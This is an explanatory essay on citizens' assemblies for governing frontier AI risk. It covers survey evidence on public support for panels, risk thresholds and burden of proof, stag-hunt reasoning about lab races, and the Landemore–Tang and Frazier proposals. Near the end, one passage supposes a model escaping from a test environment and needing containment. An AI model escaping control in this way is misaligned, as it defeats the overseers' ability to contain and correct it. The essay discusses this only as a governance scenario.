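Goldberg and colleagues tested this difference directly in the United States, Ireland and Finland, with about 2,000 respondents in each country. Respondents received a video and a summary of arguments about panels, then chose one panel from each of five imaginary pairs. The researchers randomly varied nine features, including the panel's size, its members and whether its decision was binding, to estimate each feature's effect separately.

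| Feature of the panel | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Binding decision instead of advice to officials | 4.1 percentage points lower |
| Recommendation followed by a referendum instead of advice to officials | No clear difference |
| Politicians and citizens together instead of citizens only | 5.7 percentage points higher |

Respondents also preferred larger panels, random selection and clear majorities. The results were very similar in all three countries, although Ireland has much more experience with citizens' assemblies.

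An effect of 4.1 points is fairly small. If respondents chose advisory panels 52% of the time, for example, they would choose binding ones about 48% of the time. The result shows a mild preference for advisory panels when people have to choose between two panels. Goldberg and colleagues call the public "very reluctant" to give panels binding power, but they also say the result is not a general rejection. People who had taken part in a panel were more open to binding decisions, as were those who trusted other citizens to make political decisions. Past participants made up only about 4% of the sample, though, and they may have been more favourable before they joined.

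Both studies found that people like panels more when they expect or see a result they agree with. Pilet and colleagues told half their respondents what share of the country held certain views on European integration, social benefits and immigration. Respondents then rated their support for letting a panel decide each issue. Among those who received the figures on immigration, support was about 0.3 points higher on the 0–10 scale when 70% of the country agreed with them than when 30% did. The effect on European integration was smaller. On social benefits, people in the majority were more supportive whether or not they had seen the figures, perhaps because they already knew what others thought.

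In the experiments by Goldberg and colleagues, respondents were more likely to choose a panel whose conclusion matched their own preference. Support that depends on the result is a particular problem for a binding panel, because the people who lose most need a reason to comply. Elections have the same problem, but most voters are used to losing them and can try again in a few years.

All these respondents were judging imaginary panels, and none had to obey a decision they disliked. In a more realistic test, researchers could ask people for their views on a real dispute, tell them that a panel had decided against them, and randomly vary whether the decision was advisory, binding, or binding with the approval of an elected legislature. They could then measure how many people were willing to comply in each case.

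## Proposals for a citizens' assembly on frontier AI risk

The companies that build frontier AI largely decide how much of its risk to accept. Since 2023, several writers and campaign groups have proposed giving ordinary citizens part of that decision. Their designs range from a worldwide consultation through chatbots to an American council that would choose principles for the models the government buys.

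### Who sets the limits now

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that list the capabilities they consider dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards they will use once a model has those capabilities. Each company chooses its own thresholds and can revise them. Most thresholds describe what a model can do, so they don't specify what probability of disaster would require the company to stop.

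European rules also leave much of this choice to the companies. The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code must write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the code sets no maximum probability of a disaster. By contrast, HSE, as the regulator, published limits that operators had to meet.

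In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and her co-author, Audrey Tang, recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and promised independent evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise within hours. But Landemore and Tang point out that the labs would engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds. An evaluator could then report that a company had broken its own limit, but would have no authority to impose a stricter one.

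### Why a limit needs a burden of proof

Suppose a panel decides to accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a disaster that kills a million people. At that limit, the expected number of deaths is 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 a year, although in nearly every year nobody would die.

The panel's limit is much looser than HSE's criterion for a major industrial site, which is that an accident killing 50 people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. That works out to 0.01 expected deaths a year, and the panel's limit allows 10,000 times as many. Members might still accept it if they thought frontier AI would bring far larger benefits than a chemical works, but they should see the comparison before they vote. They would also have to decide whether the limit applied to each model or to all models together. Twenty models with a 1 in 10,000 risk each would together carry a risk of about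 1 in 500.

Suppose five evaluators examine a new model and put the yearly risk of the disaster at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 50,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Three estimates are within the limit and two are above it, so whether the model passes depends on how the panel treats the disagreement.

| Rule | Estimate that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model only if every evaluator puts it above the limit | 1 in 100,000 | Release |
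| Use the middle estimate | 1 in 20,000 | Release |
| Use the average | About 1 in 450 | Stop |
| Release the model only if every evaluator puts it within the limit | 1 in 100 | Stop |

Three evaluators think the model is safe enough and the other two think it is too dangerous, so whichever side has to prove its case, the critics or the developer, fails. The panel's limit and the evidence are the same either way, so the outcome also depends on who has the burden of proof.

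Averaging seems like a neutral compromise, but the highest estimate dominates the average. Take only the two extremes, and let *w* be the probability that the most worried evaluator is right:

risk = *w* × 1/100 + (1 − *w*) × 1/100,000

This exceeds 1 in 10,000 once *w* is above about 0.9%, so a panel that gave the most worried evaluator even a 1% chance of being right would have to stop the model. But one alarmist could then block any model, so the panel would need to hear how each evaluator reached their figure and what evidence would change it.

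The burden of proof also affects how much anyone finds out, because the developer controls the model and most of the data about it. A developer that has to demonstrate safety has a reason to pay for tests that narrow the range, but it may benefit from leaving the question open if critics have to demonstrate danger.

Who should bear the burden of proof is a value judgement, like those behind inductive risk, so experts can't settle it alone. An opinion poll is also a poor way to settle it, because respondents could name a risk limit without realising that they also had to choose who bears the burden. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier 2026), an interview with Tang, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier notes that polls give only broad indications of how the public may judge different proposals.

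In an interview with a Japanese broadcaster, summarised in the public speech archive SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang said that translation is known to be safe and should keep accelerating, while developers should redirect computing power away from systems that people understand even less than rockets. In effect, Tang would make developers prove the safety of unfamiliar systems but not of familiar ones. Somebody would still have to decide which systems count as familiar, and a general-purpose model that can both translate and attack computer networks would belong in both groups.

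### A witness for rival labs and states

Leaders of AI labs say they want to slow down, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on the US government to back an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang ask why the labs don't slow down. They answer that companies are racing each other while the United States races China, and that American companies and officials use the second race as an excuse for the first, arguing that China will win if American labs slow down.

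They compare both races to a stag hunt, a game theory scenario named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Each hunter would rather share the stag, and settles for a hare only after losing confidence in the others.

Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a lab, racing is worth 6 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If *p* is the chance that the rival also slows down, slowing down is worth 10*p* on average, so the lab should do it if *p* is above 60%. A lab that is only 50% confident that its rival will slow down will race, even though both labs would be better off if both slowed down. If inspections raise its confidence to 90%, it will slow down voluntarily.

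The trust a lab needs in each rival rises quickly with the number of rivals. If a lab had five rivals and was 90% sure that each would slow down, the chance that all five would do so is only 59%, assuming they decided independently, and the lab would go back to racing. Inspections would therefore have to be very reliable and cover every lab that could spoil the agreement.

The argument also depends on what a lead is worth. If getting ahead while the rival slows down were worth 12 instead of 6, the lab would do better by racing, however much it trusted the rival. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance can't solve. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that could ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that expects a lead to be permanent, or thinks the danger is small, may disagree. Their proposal works best if the main powers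 already see the danger roughly the same way.

Landemore and Tang conclude that labs and states need verification and a witness they all believe. Evaluators paid by the labs can't reassure a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and of national governments.

A witness has to find out what is happening inside a laboratory, which is a different job from the earlier panels'. The South Korean members, for example, had to decide what they wanted. Lay members can't inspect a model, so they would depend on evaluators, just as a rival lab would. They could still choose those evaluators, hear them answer critics, and report whether a lab had refused a request for information, which they could judge without technical training. If citizens were also to set the pace, as the essay's title proposes, they would need to choose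 a limit and a burden of proof.

### A consultation in three stages

Tang and Landemore had already called for a global deliberation on AI in 2023, with Andrew Sorota. The three argued in Fortune (2023) for combining online participation, random selection and older traditions such as town meetings. In her August 2026 essay, Landemore still prefers a global process held in person and ending in a worldwide assembly, but she fears there may be too little time. She therefore proposes three stages that run at different speeds.

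In the first, people around the world would answer questions from AI companies' own chatbots about what they want from AI, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. OpenAI alone reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. AI models would draft a "global constitution" within months, with separate results for each region so that an average did not hide disagreements.

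In the second stage, people would discuss the draft with each other online, helped by AI facilitators, and could correct or replace it. In the third stage, local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. If time ran out, the earlier draft would still exist.

Landemore accepts that a text drawn from chatbot users would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the documents. This is only partly reassuring, because those corrections often took generations, and a mistaken judgement about a catastrophic risk may leave no time to correct it.

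Even a consultation of 900 million chatbot users would misrepresent public opinion if those users are more optimistic about AI than other people, as some of OpenAI's grant teams found their online recruits to be.

The result would also have limited authority. Landemore compares it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke. Her questions would produce principles, such as a rule that AI must never control weapons by itself, rather than a numerical limit on risk. A later assembly would have to consider whether people accept a 1 in 10,000 risk.

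In October, Frazier interviewed Landemore (2026) about the plan on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. She discusses why decisions about AI's purpose and limits should not belong solely to elected officials, experts and companies.

### A council for government contracts

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council for the United States. Its 100 members would be randomly selected, representative of the country, and serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions for AI models, like the one Anthropic wrote for Claude. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

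Council members would spend three months learning about AI before their term began. Government and industry experts would prepare the material, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would probably help compile and check it. The council would choose among drafts submitted by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. It would not write its own drafts.

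CAISI would test how models behaved under each draft and check that no draft left out key components or posed "undue risks". The chosen constitutions would remain in force for two years. If advances in AI made one inadequate, CAISI could recall the council and suggest amendments. The next council could keep, amend or replace the existing constitutions.

No panel in the earlier comparison made a decision with legal force. Frazier's council would come close, because the government could refuse to buy a model that did not follow one of the council's choices. But members would mainly decide how a model should behave, not whether it was too dangerous to build or release. If CAISI decided what counted as an undue risk, it would set the risk tolerance, and the citizens would choose among the drafts that passed. Frazier could give the council more say over the risk tolerance by letting members set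 the standard CAISI applied, including the burden of proof.

### The Citizens' Track

Connected by Data, the British group that was studying options for a global citizens' assembly in 2024, is now the interim secretariat of a wider campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI. The campaign wants to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. It has about 30 supporters, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, and Missions Publiques, the consultancy that helped run the Belgian panel.

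In July 2026 the campaign published a white paper recommending practical steps for including citizens in the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations process. In September it held workshops in San Francisco and Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies, so that local groups could discuss AI without waiting for a world assembly. Such assemblies could bring in people who would never answer an official invitation, but groups that organise themselves aren't a random sample, and their views may be hard to combine.

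The proposals give citizens quite different powers.

| Proposal | What citizens would do | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Landemore and Tang's global assembly | Act as a trusted witness and help set the pace | Depends on labs and states accepting it |
| Landemore's three stages | Write principles for AI | Reputational pressure, no court enforcement |
| Frazier's council | Choose three model constitutions | A condition of federal contracts |
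| Citizens' Track | Bring community views into international talks | Informs negotiators |

### Slow panels and fast models

The assemblies in the OECD's data took 47 weeks on average. A developer that released a new model every four months would release two before an assembly of that length finished, so by their last weekend members might be judging a model that was no longer in use.

Landemore's first stage deals with this by giving up discussion between participants. Frazier's council would already exist when a problem arose, so it could meet again without a new lottery or another three months of training. Frazier also mentions the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that helps large groups find statements they can agree on. It could speed up drafting, but members would still need time to learn about the subject and change their minds.

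A panel can also avoid having to decide again for each new model. Frazier argues that laws should regulate outcomes instead of technical features such as a model's size. A limit on the yearly chance of a disaster does this, because it would apply to a new model whatever its design. Evaluators would still have to update their tests, much as Cambridge's ordinance automatically adopts new versions of the federal guidelines.

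### Evidence that nobody can publish

A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may produce instructions for making one. Evaluators may also see commercial secrets or unfixed weaknesses in safeguards. If 100 assembly members received the full report, any of them could leak it, by accident or under pressure.

Members probably don't need the dangerous details to choose a risk tolerance. In the example above, they need the five estimates, the assumptions that separate the lowest from the highest, and how good the evidence is. Evaluators could explain that they disagree about how often a safeguard fails without describing how to defeat it.

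However, whoever removes the dangerous details could also remove embarrassing ones. Evaluators on both sides of the disagreement could read the full report and check that the summary was fair. A few members with security clearance could also inspect the evidence, though the other members would have to trust them.

Landemore and Tang's assembly would be the hardest to reconcile with secrecy. Tang wants every check on AI to be "thoroughly open and transparent", and a rival government has little reason to believe witnesses who can't share their evidence. The assembly could at least publish which evaluators had access, which tests they ran, and every request a lab refused.

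### Risks to people in other countries

A disaster caused by an American model could kill people anywhere. About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States, so if the deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, an American panel that accepted 100 expected deaths a year would be accepting about four in the United States and 96 elsewhere. People in other countries would have no seat on the panel, and many would benefit less from the model than Americans would.

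A worldwide lottery would give them seats. The main test so far is the 100-member Global Assembly on climate in 2021, which Fortune describes as a pilot held online alongside that year's UN climate conference. No register lists everyone in the world, so the organisers first drew places at random, giving populous areas a higher chance. Local organisations then found candidates near each place, and a second draw selected the members.

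The pilot shows that organisers can run a worldwide lottery on a small scale. It is weaker evidence that its members represented humanity, because local recruiters decided whom to approach and people had to be willing to take part. The assembly also had no power over the negotiations, so no government had a strong reason to interfere with it. An assembly that could slow down a country's most valuable companies would face much more pressure.

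Supporters have since worked on a lasting institution. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote that a Global Citizens' Assembly was being set up, focusing first on climate and the UN's COP30 conference. They hoped such a body could educate millions of people about AI governance and bring public voices into a debate that had included very few.

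If seats on a 100-member global assembly on AI were proportional to population, about 18 members would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. A country with 8 million people, or 0.1% of the world's population, would have no member in about 90% of draws. This is fair to individuals, but the American government might not accept limits from a body with four American members. Extra seats for countries with frontier labs would make their consent more likely, but would favour the people who already have the most control over AI.

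A vote could instead require a majority overall and a majority among the members from each region. This would prevent the assembly from imposing a looser limit on a region whose members thought it too dangerous. But any region could also block a stricter limit, leaving the current arrangements in place, so the assembly would need to decide beforehand what would happen if it failed to agree.

Members from authoritarian countries may also be afraid to contradict their governments. A secret ballot would protect their votes but not what they said in discussion. Lafont's objection to obeying a panel one did not choose is also harder to answer for a global assembly, because there is no elected world legislature to delegate the decision or overrule it.

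### Who could enforce a limit

Landemore suggests penalties for states and companies that refuse to take part. They could lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research, and preferential supplies of computing power and chips. These penalties would hurt a country that depends on foreign chips much more than one whose companies design them. They would therefore be weakest against the states and companies most able to build dangerous models, unless those states agree to apply them to their own industries.

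Frazier's method doesn't require a treaty. He expects few companies to give up federal contracts, and thinks private buyers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard. But a company will probably comply only if the contracts are worth more than the restriction costs it. If federal work brought in 5% of its profits and a strict limit on risk would cost it 20%, the company would be better off giving up the contracts. It could also train one model for the government and others for everyone else, which Frazier allows. This is acceptable for a constitution that shapes how a model answers officials, but a catastrophic risk could come from the other models.

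An elected legislature could require any model released in its territory to meet a panel's risk limit. This requirement would not cover models released only abroad or used only inside a company. International enforcement might be possible if states were in a stag hunt, where each prefers a shared slowdown as long as the others also slow down. Those states would need only evidence that the others were complying. A state that wanted to race regardless would need a stronger reason to stop.

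### Who runs the assembly

If the convenor invited only the three most optimistic evaluators in the example, every estimate would be within the limit, so the model would pass under all four rules. The members could deliberate honestly and still approve a model that two serious evaluators considered far too dangerous.

Landemore's first stage is especially open to influence by AI companies, which would own the models that question people and summarise their answers. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models' answers with World Values Survey responses from 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's and covered a narrower range of moral views. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft to create a record of their disagreements, but concedes that a few companies would still control them all. She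 wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't end up controlling the process.

The UN would be less dependent on the companies, but its member states have interests of their own. In Frazier's plan, industry experts would help train the assembly's members, companies could submit drafts, and a government body, CAISI, would screen the drafts. These roles aren't improper, since companies know how their models work, but together they give insiders a lot of influence over the options. The public could also submit a draft with 100,000 signatures, which would partly counter that influence, although CAISI would screen those drafts too.

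No convenor is neutral on frontier AI, so it may be safer to divide the convenor's powers. One body could pay for the assembly, another could run the lottery, and supporters and critics of faster development could each nominate some of the evaluators.

### Limits beforehand and review afterwards

Many of these difficulties would be smaller if citizens set limits in advance and reviewed conduct later, leaving incidents to specialists. An assembly is well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear and for what purpose, and it can take months to decide. If a model escapes from a test environment, specialists have to find out what happened and contain the model within hours. They may also need information that would be dangerous to share with an assembly of 100 people.

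The assembly could still limit what officials do in an emergency. It might decide beforehand that a regulator can suspend a model immediately if two independent evaluators put its risk above the limit. The regulator would have to publish its reasons within 30 days and lift the suspension after 90 days unless a court extended it. The specialists would then act quickly within bounds that citizens had discussed calmly. A later assembly could examine whether the regulator and the company had followed the rules.

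This arrangement fits what lay panels have done well. The Cambridge board, for example, set conditions and left inspections to a permanent committee. But specialists would keep a good deal of power, because they would decide whether an event was an incident and whether it met the conditions for suspension. If the assembly set a limit without a burden of proof, the specialists would have to choose that burden during the emergency. An assembly may also fail to foresee a danger, so its rules need a default for cases they don't cover.

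A more serious weakness of review is that a million deaths can't be undone, so a reviewing assembly would be useful only if it caught bad decisions before a disaster. It couldn't do this by looking at the safety record, because ten years without a disaster would be likely whether a developer was reckless or careful. If the true risk were 1 in 100 per year, 100 times the panel's limit, the chance of ten years without a disaster would still be 90%. At 1 in 100,000 per year, it would be 99.99%.

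The reviewers would have to look at decisions and near misses instead. They could check whether evaluators saw the model before its release, whether the company reported the highest estimate as well as the lowest, and what it did when a safeguard failed without hurting anyone. It would be better to choose the reviewers by a new lottery, because members who had set the limit might be reluctant to find fault with it. The reviewers would also need a legal right to the company's records, since a developer that had hidden a near miss would be unlikely to volunteer the evidence.
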